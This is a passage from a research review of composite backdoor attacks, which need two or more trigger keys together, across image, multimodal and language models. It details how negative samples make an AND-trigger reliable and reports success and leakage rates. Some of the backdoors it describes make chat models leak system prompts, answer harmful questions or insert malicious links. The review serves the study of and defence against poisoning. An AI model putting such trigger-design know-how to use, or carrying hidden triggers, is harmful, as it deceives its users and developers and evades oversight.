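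### The region between two classes

Lin and colleagues explain the attack with a map of the network's decisions. Each image is a point, with images of class A in one region and images of class B in another. An image that contains objects from both classes lies between these regions, in an area where the clean network answers either A or B. Poisoned training assigns this area to the target label C, while the regions around ordinary A and B images keep their labels.

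A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose an ordinary image of A gives logits of 6 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, and an ordinary image of B gives 0 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. Suppose also that an image containing both gives the average of these logits, weighted by how much of the image each object takes up.

| Image | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
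| all A | 6 | 0 | 4 | A |
| three quarters A, one quarter B | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 | A |
| half A, half B | 3 | 3 | 4 | C |
| one quarter A, three quarters B | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | B |
| all B | 0 | 6 | 4 | B |

In this example, C has the highest logit when A takes up between one third and two thirds of the image and B fills the rest. Ordinary images of an unrelated class K give logits of 6 for K and 0 for every other class. If A and K each fill half the image, the logits are 3 for A, 3 for K and 2 for C, so the backdoor does not activate. It still activates when A, B and K all appear, as long as K takes up less than 40% of the image and A and B share the rest equally.

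This AND needs no gate neuron, but it requires C's logit to be fairly high on every ordinary image of A or B, which reduces the margin by which the network classifies those images correctly. That may be why the CIFAR-10 network lost the most accuracy when only its last layer could change. With more layers to retrain, the network can compute the combination separately and raise C's logit only when both keys are present.

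Lin and colleagues observed a related change in a face-verification network, which converts each face into a list of 1,024 numbers and treats two photographs as the same person if their lists are close. They trained it to give pictures of A and B together lists close to those for pictures of C. The training also moved the lists for A and B much further apart. On a separate set of photographs, the network was 88.6% accurate and the attack succeeded 80.1% of the time.

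They call the rule that the network learns an "XOR-like condition". XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two things is true:

| Class A | Class B | Answer of the backdoored network | A AND B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | the usual label | false | false |
| present | absent | A | false | true |
| absent | present | B | false | true |
| present | present | C | true | false |

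The network should output C exactly when AND is true. XOR is true when only one of the two classes appears, and the image should then keep that class's label. The phrase may refer to those cases, but it is misleading as a description of the trigger. It also makes the backdoor sound harder to compute than it is, since one ReLU neuron can compute an AND of two inputs but not an XOR.

### The missing false triggered rate

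The published results only partly cover the two middle rows of this table. In the classification tasks, the ordinary test images include A alone and B alone, so clean accuracy partly reflects how the network handles them. Airplanes make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a serious problem with them would noticeably lower overall accuracy. A similar problem would be hard to detect in the face network, which has 1,283 classes. If it misidentified half of all photographs of A and B, and everyone had the same number of photographs, its accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

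More importantly, Lin and colleagues report no false triggered rate for pictures of A with someone other than B, although they tested pictures of A and B with a third person. A face-recognition system will often process pictures of several people, and a backdoor that responds to A with anyone would soon attract attention. Their results therefore show that A and B together are usually enough to activate the backdoor, but not that both are necessary.

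Ma and colleagues did test each half of their trigger separately. The trigger was a white square added to a picture of a smiling face. When the attacker could only supply training data, the full trigger succeeded 92.6% of the time. A smile alone produced the target label in 3.9% of cases, and the square alone in 9.6%. When the attacker also controlled the training, these false trigger rates fell to 1.8% and 0.4%. These numbers can't replace the missing ones, because the square is an artificial pattern and the training included negative samples.

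### Triggers that occur naturally

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, classify the composite attack as a semantic backdoor, which responds to meaningful content instead of an added pattern, and note that there is little research on such backdoors. The closest successor to the umbrella experiment is in *CIS-BA*, by Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), who also used COCO photographs of people holding umbrellas overhead but changed only the labels. In 1,779 of 118,287 photographs, they either relabelled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's label. People holding umbrellas in other positions kept their correct labels, so the dataset already contained negative samples.

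Zhao and colleagues then filmed people moving umbrellas into and out of the trigger position. Across two detectors and both kinds of attack, the average success rate was between 95% and 98%. In frames where the umbrella was in the wrong position, the average false triggered rate was between 0.5% and 3.9%. The highest rate for a single video was 11%. That video had 817 such frames at 60 frames per second, so the errors total about a second and a half of film. Because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, the percentages depend on a small number of separate situations.

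In the video with the most errors, the mistakes occurred when the umbrella was close to the edge of the permitted range. This is a general difficulty with spatial keys, because an umbrella can be almost overhead and training has to place the boundary somewhere, whereas a person is either in the picture or not. The test also doesn't cover every combination, because it measures both objects in the wrong arrangement but not a person without an umbrella.

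Predictions from one of the detectors give some evidence of where it combines the two objects. This detector makes predictions on several grids of different resolutions laid over the image. In a picture of three people, only one of whom met the trigger condition, the 40 × 40 grid had a high stop-sign score at that person and low scores at the other two. The finer 80 × 80 grid showed no such response. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its cells draw on too small an area of the image to include both the person and the umbrella.

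Other triggers combine an object with one of its properties. The image-segmentation attack in *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) requires an object to have both a pattern on it and a certain colour.

In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that list the objects in a photograph, again by changing only labels. On COCO, the trigger was a person, a car and a traffic light together, and the backdoored network was meant to omit the traffic light. On two versions of VOC, the trigger was a person and a car, and the network was meant to omit the car. Clean networks already missed the object in 9 to 37% of triggered photographs, so Chen and colleagues counted only photographs that the clean network had labelled correctly. The attack succeeded on 85 to 96% of these, depending on the network and the dataset.

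When the backdoor hides one of its two trigger objects, only one kind of partial trigger can reveal leakage, where the backdoor activates without both objects present. For example, if a person and a car together make the network omit the car, a picture of a person without a car can't reveal this because there is no car to omit. Testing for leakage requires pictures of cars without people.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that the attacker can't activate such a backdoor at will, because it depends on pictures that happen to contain the right objects. Chen and colleagues had tried to get around this by pasting television sets into pictures of cars, and the attack succeeded 91.8% of the time. But they had also added pictures with pasted-in objects to the training set, which an attacker who controls only the labels can't do.

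Common combinations cause a different problem for the attacker, because ordinary photographs can activate the backdoor by accident. About 5% of the VOC training photographs contained both a person and a car, so a similar share of ordinary test photographs should activate it. Xu, Yang and colleagues repeated the attack in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2026) and measured the damage separately for the class whose labels the attacker had changed. Average precision for that class was only 74.8% on one version of VOC and 72.6% on the other. The averages over all 20 classes were 91.8% and 91.3%, which hide most of the loss, but an owner who checked each class separately would have a good chance of noticing it.

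A rarer combination can reduce this damage. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, found a similar effect in networks that predict vehicles' paths. When the trigger was just a car in a certain position, errors on ordinary traffic increased, probably because many ordinary scenes had a car in the same place. The network more easily learned a trigger that combined position with a braking manoeuvre.

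Adding objects to the combination makes it even rarer, but it also weakened the attack of Chen and colleagues. They compared triggers of two to six objects, with 280 poisoned photographs for each, and the success rate fell as the number of objects grew. They argue that a longer trigger has more partial versions, and that photographs of these, which keep their correct labels, train the network not to respond. The five triggers also used different objects, so length may not be the only cause. In the face experiment of Lin and colleagues, the training set had no pictures with only some of the key people together, and going from two key people to four lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points.

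## How training teaches a network to ignore part of a trigger

Suppose an attacker trains a network on clean examples and on examples that contain both key A and key B, which carry the target label. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the training labels. No training example contains one key without the other, so the loss is the same whatever the network does with a partial trigger. Four different rules fit the data perfectly:

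| Key A | Key B | Training label, full triggers only | Training label, negative samples added | Rule "A" | Rule "B" | Rule "A or B" | Rule "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| present | absent | no examples | correct | target | correct | target | correct |
| absent | present | no examples | correct | correct | target | target | correct |
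| present | present | target | target | target | target | target | target |

Negative samples, which contain one key and keep their correct label, fill the two empty rows for A alone and B alone. The only rule that then fits is "A and B". The attacker needs both kinds of negative sample, because samples with A alone rule out the rules "A" and "A or B" but not "B".

The same ambiguity occurs in ordinary machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the image. Position and shape both predicted the label in training, so nothing in the data favoured shape. Lin and colleagues address a similar problem with mixed samples, which make the join between two images useless as a cue.

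### Why the stronger key tends to win

When several rules fit, the result depends on which one training reaches first. Suppose a simple network adds w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to the target label's logit, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two keys and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its key. If key A has a strength of 1 and key B a strength of 0.2, w₁ grows five times as fast as w₂. A key's contribution is its weight times its strength, so A contributes 25 times as much as B. When the full trigger adds 10.4 to the logit, A accounts for 10 of it and B for 0.4. If the correct class leads the target label by 6, A activates the backdoor with or without B.

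Negative samples reverse this. Suppose the full trigger should add 8 to the logit and A alone only 4, which is 2 above and 2 below the lead of 6. Key B then has to supply the other 4. Because its strength is only 0.2, it needs a weight of 20, while A needs a weight of only 4. The network must amplify the weaker key, which works only if that key reliably produces a signal.

### An image key and a question key

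*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) contains the clearest experiments on this. In visual question answering, a model gives a short answer to a question about a photograph. The image key was a small square patch in the centre of the photograph, and the question key was the word "consider" at the start of the question. When both were present, the model was supposed to answer "wallet".

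Walmer and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and split the poisoned examples into three equal parts. One part had both keys and the answer "wallet". The other two had only the image key or only the question key, and kept the correct answer. They also trained models without the negative samples, using full triggers for the entire 1%. Each row below is an average over eight models that started from different random weights:

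| Image key | Negative samples | Success with both keys | Image key only | Question key only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain magenta patch | no | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| plain magenta patch | yes | 78.5% | 0.05% | 22.7% |
| optimised patch | no | 99.99% | 0.02% | 98.2% |
| optimised patch | yes | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Without negative samples, the models learned the rule "question key" and ignored the patch, yet they had the highest success rates. The models with negative samples had a third as many full triggers to learn from. This difference may have lowered their success rates a little, but it cannot explain the fall from 98.2% to 1.1% in the last column.

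With an optimised patch and negative samples, the backdoor is close to a true AND. Ordinary accuracy is almost unchanged, at 60.70% compared with 60.75% for clean models.

### When one key does not reach the network

Negative samples worked much less well with the plain patch because of how these models process images. An object detector first processes the photograph and passes a description of 36 regions to the rest of the model. The detector comes from a trusted third party and is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the rest of the model trains, so it never learned to recognise the patch. Walmer and colleagues inspected its output and found that a plain patch often produced no new detection or an inconsistent one. For example, the detector sometimes identified the magenta square as a lit screen. The optimised patches were designed to make the detector report one particular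 object, such as purple flowers, and they did so consistently.

If the patch doesn't change the detector's output, an example with both keys gives the model the same input as an example with only the question key. The training set labels the two differently, so no setting of the weights can fit both labels.

A short calculation shows how well this accounts for the numbers. Let f be the fraction of photographs in which the patch leaves a usable trace, and suppose that the model behaves correctly on those. On the rest, it cannot distinguish the full trigger from the question key alone, so the backdoor activates with the same probability p in both cases:

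success rate with both keys = f + (1 − f)p

success rate with the question key only = (1 − f)p

Subtracting the second from the first gives f, which is 78.5 − 22.7 = 55.8% for the plain patch and 98.3 − 1.1 = 97.2% for the optimised patch. Walmer and colleagues also trained backdoors with the patch as the only trigger, which gives a separate estimate of how often it gets through. These backdoors succeeded 61.2% of the time with the plain patch and 97.3% with the optimised one, close to the calculated values. For the plain patch, p comes out at 51%, which makes sense because half of the training examples with the question key had the target label and half had the correct one.

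Walmer and colleagues made the plain patch easier to detect by increasing its width from 5% to 20% of the photograph's shorter side. Success with both keys rose from 65% to 89%, and activation by the question key alone fell from 41% to 10%. Increasing the poisoned share of the training set from 0.1% to 10% also reduced activation by the question key alone, from 45% to 14%. The optimised patch needed far less poisoned data. At 0.1%, the question key alone activated the backdoor only 1.3% of the time.

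They then repeated the attack with four detectors and ten question-answering models. Both the detector and the question-answering model limited the results. With the same detector and plain patches, the smallest model responded to the question key alone 27% of the time and the largest 14%, while success with both keys was about 77 to 78% for each. The larger model apparently made better use of the same faint signal. Walmer and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack.

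These runs produced 240 dual-key models. Together with 240 clean models and 360 with single-key backdoors, they make up TrojVQA, a public collection of 840 models for testing defences. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a later detection method that researchers tested on TrojVQA.

### Which key is easier

Text also dominates in models without this kind of frozen object detector. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a model that edits photographs according to written instructions. The keys were a picture element, such as eyeglasses, and a word or phrase, such as "anonymous", and the target was a fixed image of a cat. In one set of experiments, every poisoned example had both keys.

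For each combination of keys, they computed a score v, which is the output's similarity to the target image minus its similarity to the normal output. They then measured how far the keys worked together:

interaction = v(both) − v(image key) − v(text key) + v(neither)

If the full trigger raises the score by 1, the interaction is 1 for a perfect AND, 0 for a backdoor that responds to only one of the keys, and −1 for a backdoor that responds to either key alone. The measured values were between −0.22 and −0.01, so there was no sign of an AND. Wang and colleagues also divided the credit for the full effect between the keys, and the text key received 0.85 to 1.00 while the image key received at most 0.11.

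The image keys did work when trained as the only trigger, succeeding 61 to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the text keys. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text key produces stronger and more consistent training signals, and that the model discards fine image detail when it combines the two inputs, but they did not test either explanation.

Their other experiments show that ambiguous data cannot be the only cause. They added examples that paired the image key alone with the target image, so the loss now penalised any model that ignored the image key. The image key's share of the credit still never exceeded 0.14. They did not try negative samples, and it is uncertain whether these would have produced an AND here.

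Newer models that combine text and images have the same imbalance. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two of them with negative samples and found that the image key alone almost never activated the backdoor, while in some cases the text key alone activated it more than 60% of the time. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that image triggers are less stable than text triggers and depend more on the model. A dual-key attack in that benchmark succeeded about 98% of the time for one kind of target but much less often for another.

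A model can learn to respond almost entirely to one key even when both keys are ordinary words. Huang and colleagues put one word in the instruction and another in the text that LLaMA-7B, a language model, had to classify. After training on full triggers only, the word in the text activated the backdoor by itself 99.96% of the time. The word in the instruction did so 1.86% of the time, which is no more than a clean model's error rate. When training also included negative samples, both rates were below 3%.

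The word in the text may have dominated because LLaMA-7B learned it more easily than the instruction word. In Huang and colleagues' single-key experiments, with 1% of the data poisoned, a backdoor triggered by the text word alone succeeded 92.4% of the time. One triggered by the instruction word alone succeeded 16.7% of the time, about as often as a clean model gives the target answer. In four other language models, the instruction word was easier to learn at this poisoning rate. If ease of learning decides which key dominates, the instruction word should dominate in those models when the training set has only full triggers, but they report that test only for LLaMA-7B.

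Research on shortcut learning, in which networks rely on a convenient cue instead of the intended one, supports this account. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, as the parts of a trigger do when a network is trained only on full triggers. When tested on images where the cues disagreed, all three architectures relied mainly on colour, and two ignored the other cues entirely. The order of preference was stable across ten random starts. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead, so they could learn other cues but didn't when colour was enough. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour simple cues because many more weight settings implement them.

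*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it. When two features predicted the label equally well, networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they could prefer it even when the other feature predicted the label better. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, enlarging one shape made the network favour it. This fits the effect of patch size in Walmer and colleagues' experiments.

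Hermann and colleagues found little of this bias in linear models, which seems to conflict with the two-weight calculation above. But each of their features matched the label in only 90% of examples, so the features sometimes disagreed, and the model learned from those examples how much weight to give each feature. Two keys that always appear together provide no such examples.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proves that linear networks learn shortcut features faster than other features, and that shortcut features keep more influence on the output after training has finished. The proof concerns shortcuts present in most of the training data, so it applies only loosely to a trigger that appears in 1% of the data.

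An experiment in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) is the closest parallel to negative samples. When a low-level cue and a harder one were equally present, the network relied more on the low-level cue. After the researchers added examples in which the low-level cue was misleading, the network began to use the harder cue as well.

However, training on full triggers does not always produce a one-key backdoor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the phrase "tell me seriously" as a trigger, without negative samples. The full phrase succeeded 99.2% of the time and "seriously" alone 20.9%. Keeping more of a trigger's words could raise the rate. The model therefore needed more than "seriously", although the result does not rule out that "tell me" would have been enough. By contrast, Yang and colleagues got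 a 94% success rate from a single detail of their cinema sentence. Because the training data are ambiguous, several outcomes are possible, and networks often but not always learn to respond to the easiest single key.

### More than two keys

A trigger with n keys has 2ⁿ − 2 partial triggers, a number that more than doubles with each added key:

| Keys | With one key | With two | With three | With four | All partial triggers |
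|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 30 |

If the poisoned examples contain only full triggers, the truth table's rows for partial triggers stay empty. The network could respond or not respond in each of these rows, so 4 rules fit the data for two keys, 64 for three and about a billion for five. Covering every row takes many more poisoned examples. If full triggers make up 1% of the training set and each kind of partial trigger gets the same number of examples, the poisoned share is 3% for two keys, 7% for three and 31% for five.

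A network may not need negative samples for every partial trigger. If removing a key never makes the backdoor more likely to activate, then for a trigger with n keys it is enough to train on the n partial triggers that lack exactly one key, because every smaller partial trigger is one of these with more keys removed. For five keys, that means 5 kinds of negative sample instead of 30. A gate neuron with positive weights satisfies this assumption, but a network with negative weights might not. It could learn to respond to key C when A and B are both absent, and no example lacking just one key would correct that.

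Negative samples with single keys are a worse choice because, with three keys, the network can still learn the rule "any two keys", which fits every example. The attack of Vu and colleagues had this gap, while the negative examples of Adler and colleagues all lacked exactly one input. Neither study reports a direct test of generalisation, which would leave some kinds of partial trigger out of training and measure the false triggered rate on those. Huang and colleagues propose handling three parts of a prompt by treating two of them as a unit, but they tested only two keys. They also expect that with many parts it would become hard to prevent every false activation.

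A network may not learn to require every part of a trigger, even when its training data includes negative samples for each part. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* reports a two-key attack trained with negative samples for both keys. On one of two datasets, partial triggers activated the backdoor 46% of the time and the full trigger activated it 43% of the time.

The number of negative samples matters as well as their variety. Huang and colleagues poisoned 3% of the training data for the language model GPT-J with full triggers. When they added as many negative samples of each kind as full-trigger samples, the instruction key alone activated the backdoor 3.4% of the time. This rose to 35% when they added half as many. Adding more could slightly reduce the success rate of the full trigger, since every negative sample also trains the network to answer correctly when a key is present.

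## Triggers spread across a language model's prompt

The composite attack of Huang and colleagues puts one ordinary word in a prompt's instruction, which describes the task, and another in its input, the text to work on. They tested five models with six to seven billion parameters each (LLaMA-7B, LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B, GPT-J-6B and BLOOM-7B) on three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Instruction key | Input key | Attacker's output |
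|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | name one of six emotions in a message | "instantly" | "frankly" | "joy" |
| Twitter | label a tweet as hateful or normal | "instantly" | "exactly" | "Normal" |
| Alpaca | follow a wide range of instructions | "consider" | "done" | an answer that ends with a malicious link |

Attackers split the trigger words so that each part of the prompt looks less unusual. On the Emotion dataset, adding both words to the instruction raised its perplexity by about 1,600, while adding one raised it by about 500. This advantage disappears when a filter checks the whole prompt at once. Splitting the words raised the whole prompt's perplexity by 27, compared with 31 when both were in the instruction and 22 when both were in the input.

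Unlike the false triggered rate, the attack success rate on Emotion includes messages that really are joyful, so even a clean LLaMA-7B has a rate of 16.5%. The poisoning rate includes only full triggers, but each full trigger came with five negative samples. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the Emotion training set therefore had 480 full triggers and 2,400 negative samples, which together equal 18% of the original 16,000 examples.

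### How the gate forms

At that 3% rate, LLaMA-7B answered "joy" to every Emotion prompt that contained the full trigger. Huang and colleagues also tested seven kinds of prompt with a trigger word missing or in the wrong part, and none produced "joy" more than 2.06% of the time. The clean model's error rates on the same tests were between 2.2% and 3.0%, so the backdoor added no measurable false triggering. Accuracy on ordinary messages was 93.0%, about one percentage point higher than the clean model's.

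With fewer poisoned examples, the models learned to respond to the trigger words before they learned to require both. At 1% poisoning, the attack on GPT-J-6B had a success rate of 81.5%, but the instruction word alone activated the backdoor 32.9% of the time. At 3% poisoning, the success rate rose to 96.2% and activation by the instruction word alone fell to 3.4%.

LLaMA-7B was at an even earlier stage at 1% poisoning. Its success rate was 28.1%, but much of that came from joyful messages. Removing the 16.5% that the clean model also labels "joy" gives a rough success rate for the rest:

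(28.1 − 16.5) / (100 − 16.5) ≈ 14%

The input word alone produced "joy" on 16.7% of messages that were not joyful. The full trigger therefore worked no better than one of its keys, and the model had a weak single-key backdoor instead of one that required every key.

More poisoning did not always make the attack more successful. When the poisoning rate rose from 3% to 5%, the success rate fell from 94.5% to 76.7% for BLOOM-7B and from 96.2% to 84.7% for GPT-J-6B. At 10%, both were close to 100%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had temporarily learned too much from the negative samples and begun to treat the trigger words as a reason not to activate. BLOOM-7B's false triggered rates also fell, from about 2% to about 1%, as would be expected if the model had become too reluctant to activate. The ratio of negative samples to full triggers was the same at every poisoning rate, so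 it cannot explain the dips. The dips could also be due to chance differences between training runs, since the averages come from three repeated evaluations and Huang and colleagues do not mention repeating the training.

At 10% poisoning, all five models had success rates near 100% on all three datasets, with false triggered rates close to zero. Emotion and Twitter test the instruction key only narrowly, because all prompts within each dataset used the same instruction, while Alpaca's instructions vary much more.

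In a smaller test, LLaMA2-7B learned triggers of three and four words spread over the two parts, again with success rates near 100%. Huang and colleagues did not report false triggered rates for these longer triggers, so the model may have responded even when only some of the words were present.

### Model size

Huang and colleagues repeated the Emotion experiment with three sizes of LLaMA. For each model, the table gives the success rate and the highest of the seven false triggered rates:

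| Poisoning rate | 7B: success | 7B: highest false rate | 13B: success | 13B: highest false rate | 30B: success | 30B: highest false rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.5% | 3.0% | 15.9% | 2.5% | 16.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 28.1% | 16.7% | 70.0% | 24.4% | 50.8% | 39.4% |
| 3% | 100% | 2.1% | 89.9% | 3.6% | 96.5% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 0.7% | 99.97% | 1.5% | 50.3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 1.7% | 98.2% | 2.7% | 100% | 1.2% |
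| 15% | 100% | 2.1% | 99.7% | 2.5% | 99.8% | 1.0% |

"Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models" concludes that larger models are harder to backdoor, because the 7B model needed 3% poisoning for a stable result, the 13B model 5% and the 30B model 10%. The evidence is weak. At 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded least often on the 7B model, and at 3% it succeeded more often on the 30B model than on the 13B model. The 30B model appears to need 10% only because its success rate dropped at 5%, and that drop resembles the dips in BLOOM-7B and GPT-J-6B.

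Which word had the stronger effect also depended on model size. At 1% poisoning, the input word alone activated the backdoor in the 30B model 39.4% of the time, and the instruction word alone did so 0.6% of the time. In the 13B model, the instruction word was stronger, at 17.0% compared with 4.8%. Only the 13B model had begun to combine the two words. Its success rate with both words, corrected for joyful messages, was about 64%, while the 30B model's was about 41%, barely more than with the input word alone.

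### Right words in the wrong places

The attack requires each word to be in its own part of the prompt, so a prompt with both words in the instruction should not activate the backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that it often did. The next table gives their results for LLaMA-7B on Emotion at 3% poisoning, with three different sets of training examples:

| Words in the test prompt | Full triggers only | Single-word negative samples added | Misplaced pairs also added |
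|---|---|---|---|
| each word in its place | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| instruction word only, in its place | 0.9% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| input word only, in its place | 99.96% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| input word only, in the instruction | 86.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| both words in the instruction | 89.8% | 54.2% | 2.1% |
| both words in the input | 99.9% | 46.1% | 1.6% |
| the two words swapped | 87.2% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

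When trained on full triggers without negative samples, the model learned to respond to "frankly" almost anywhere in the prompt. Adding negative samples that contained only one of the words made it require both. But placing both words in the same part of the prompt, which no training example had done, still activated the backdoor about half the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was not very sensitive to the position of the words.

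That is broadly right, but a model that only checked whether both words were present should also have responded when they were swapped, and this one did so only 9.1% of the time. A gate that adds up evidence could produce this pattern if a word counted for less in the wrong place. Suppose a word counts 1 in its proper place and 0.5 elsewhere, and the threshold is 1.5. The full trigger then scores 2, two trigger words in the same part of the prompt score 1.5, right at the threshold, and a swapped pair scores 1.

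Alternatively, the model may have learned the order of the words. "Instantly" always came before "frankly" in the full trigger and always after it in a swapped pair. If the two words appeared in random order when they were in the same part of the prompt, "instantly" would come first about half the time, which fits the measured rates of 54.2% and 46.1%. The published rates combine both orders, so they don't distinguish between the two explanations.

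Huang and colleagues solved the problem by adding negative samples of all three misplaced pairs, which reduced every false triggered rate to the clean model's level. Testing only with missing words would not have revealed the problem, since those false triggered rates were already below 7%.

### A word and a picture

For models that also accept images, Huang and colleagues used a two-part trigger: a small red patch in the centre of the picture and the word "perhaps" in the question. The word alone activated the backdoor in some cases more than 60% of the time, while the patch alone hardly ever did.

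Poisoning more of the training data reduced this leakage. For LLaMA-7B on questions about photographs, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased the success rate from 89.0% to 95.7% and cut activation by the word alone from 21.9% to 6.0%. At 10%, every combination of model and dataset had a success rate above 92% and false triggered rates below 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a meaningful word gives the model a stronger signal than a plain red square, but they did not test this, for example by replacing the square with something more meaningful. The improvement with more poisoned data suggests that the model could detect the square in most pictures but needed more examples to learn to depend on it.

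### A word and a minimum length

The *MetaBackdoor* attack uses prompt length as a trigger. Wen and colleagues measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They first used length as the only trigger, and models from four families learned it with success rates of at least 96%.

A language model has no explicit counter for length, but it receives information about the position of each token. Wen and colleagues found that the backdoor responded to how far apart the tokens appeared to be. They took a model with a threshold of 90 tokens and gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens with altered position numbers. Adding 40 or 80 to every number had no effect. Doubling the numbers, which also doubles the distances between tokens, raised the rate at which the model gave the target label from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

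These distances change only slightly with each extra token, so the model did not learn an exact cutoff. In another experiment, the backdoor was supposed to reveal the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% from 67 onwards. The umbrella attack on object detectors had a similar problem, and most mistakes occurred when the umbrella was almost overhead.

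For the composite trigger, the input had to start with the meaningless string "cf" and reach the minimum length. The training data had 3,000 ordinary examples and 300 of each of three other kinds: short inputs with "cf", long inputs without it and long inputs with it. Only the last kind had the attacker's output. Although the data included each half of the trigger without the other, the model began to respond to inputs with "cf" that were still below the minimum length. Wen and colleagues attribute this to "cf" being a distinct signal, while length is a gradual one.

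Wen and colleagues then added more negative samples that contained "cf" and were just below the length threshold. After this, inputs with "cf" produced the target label about as rarely as in a clean model at every length below the threshold, and the backdoor activated reliably above it. They show this as a curve, without percentages, and do not describe the results for long inputs without "cf". In their tests with length as the only trigger, the same kind of sampling made the cutoff sharper but lowered the highest success rate.

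With a gradual key such as length, the attacker also has to choose how close the negative samples are to the boundary, because samples far below it do little to teach the model where to start responding.

### Keys in different turns of a conversation

A chat model receives the earlier messages along with the newest one, so an attacker can split a trigger across turns. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024) used topics as the parts of the trigger. In one version, the user asked about robbery in one turn and drugs in another. In the other version, a harmless conversation about banks came before a question about robbery. The model was supposed to refuse a harmful question asked alone but answer it once both topics had come up.

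| Model | Success, two harmful topics | Success, bank and robbery | Refusals with one harmful topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 76% | 86% | 92% and 88% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 93% | 96% and 96% |

The refusal rates are for the two versions of the attack. Clean models refused 94 to 95% of the same questions, so Vicuna's backdoor caused no visible leakage and TinyLlama's caused a little at most. Each rate comes from 100 conversations, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

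Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models learn such backdoors more easily, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite. The two models differ in more than size, and neither study trained enough models to establish a general trend. Wen and colleagues found that when length was the only trigger, success rates were near 100% for every model they tried between 270 million and 12 billion parameters.

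The tests with two harmful topics also don't show whether the model needed those two topics in particular. A model that answered any second harmful question would have passed the tests for full triggers and single topics. Hao and colleagues report no rate for conversations that combine one of the chosen topics with a different harmful one.

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, put a short key in each of the user's first two messages. The backdoor made the model refuse a harmless request. They compared rare strings ("bb" and "cf"), names placed before the messages ("John" and "Jeff") and strings chosen by an optimisation program. The training data included negative samples with one key. The table gives the share of conversations that ended in a refusal for the first two kinds of key:

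| Model and keys | Poisoning rate | No key | First key only | Second key only | Both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare strings | 5% | 0% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Mistral-7B, names | 5% | 0.04% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare strings | 5% | 35.5% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare strings | 10% | 13.7% | 30.6% | 59.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare strings | 20% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 99.7% |
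| Llama-3-8B, names | 5% | 8.4% | 11.9% | 36.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, names | 10% | 6.8% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, names | 20% | 6.6% | 42.1% | 9.4% | 89.7% |

Mistral-7B learned a selective backdoor from the smallest poisoned set, but Llama-3-8B did not. With rare strings as keys and 5% poisoning, Llama-3-8B refused more than a third of ordinary requests, and adding one key made little difference, so this was a general tendency to refuse rather than leakage. At 10%, it refused fewer ordinary requests, but the second key alone caused refusals 59.8% of the time, which is clear leakage. When the keys were names, the first key alone activated the backdoor more often as the poisoning rate rose. Tong and colleagues suggest that the smaller model learns backdoors more easily, but a difference of one billion parameters poorly explains such a large gap.

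When Tong and colleagues swapped the two keys for Mistral-7B, the backdoor still activated between 70% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the keys and the poisoning rate. In the attack of Huang and colleagues, swapped words rarely worked once the training data included single-word negative samples. The order may matter less in a conversation because the two user messages have the same role, whereas an instruction and an input have different roles. When Tong and colleagues moved the second key to the third message, the success rate varied much more, from 12% to 76%.

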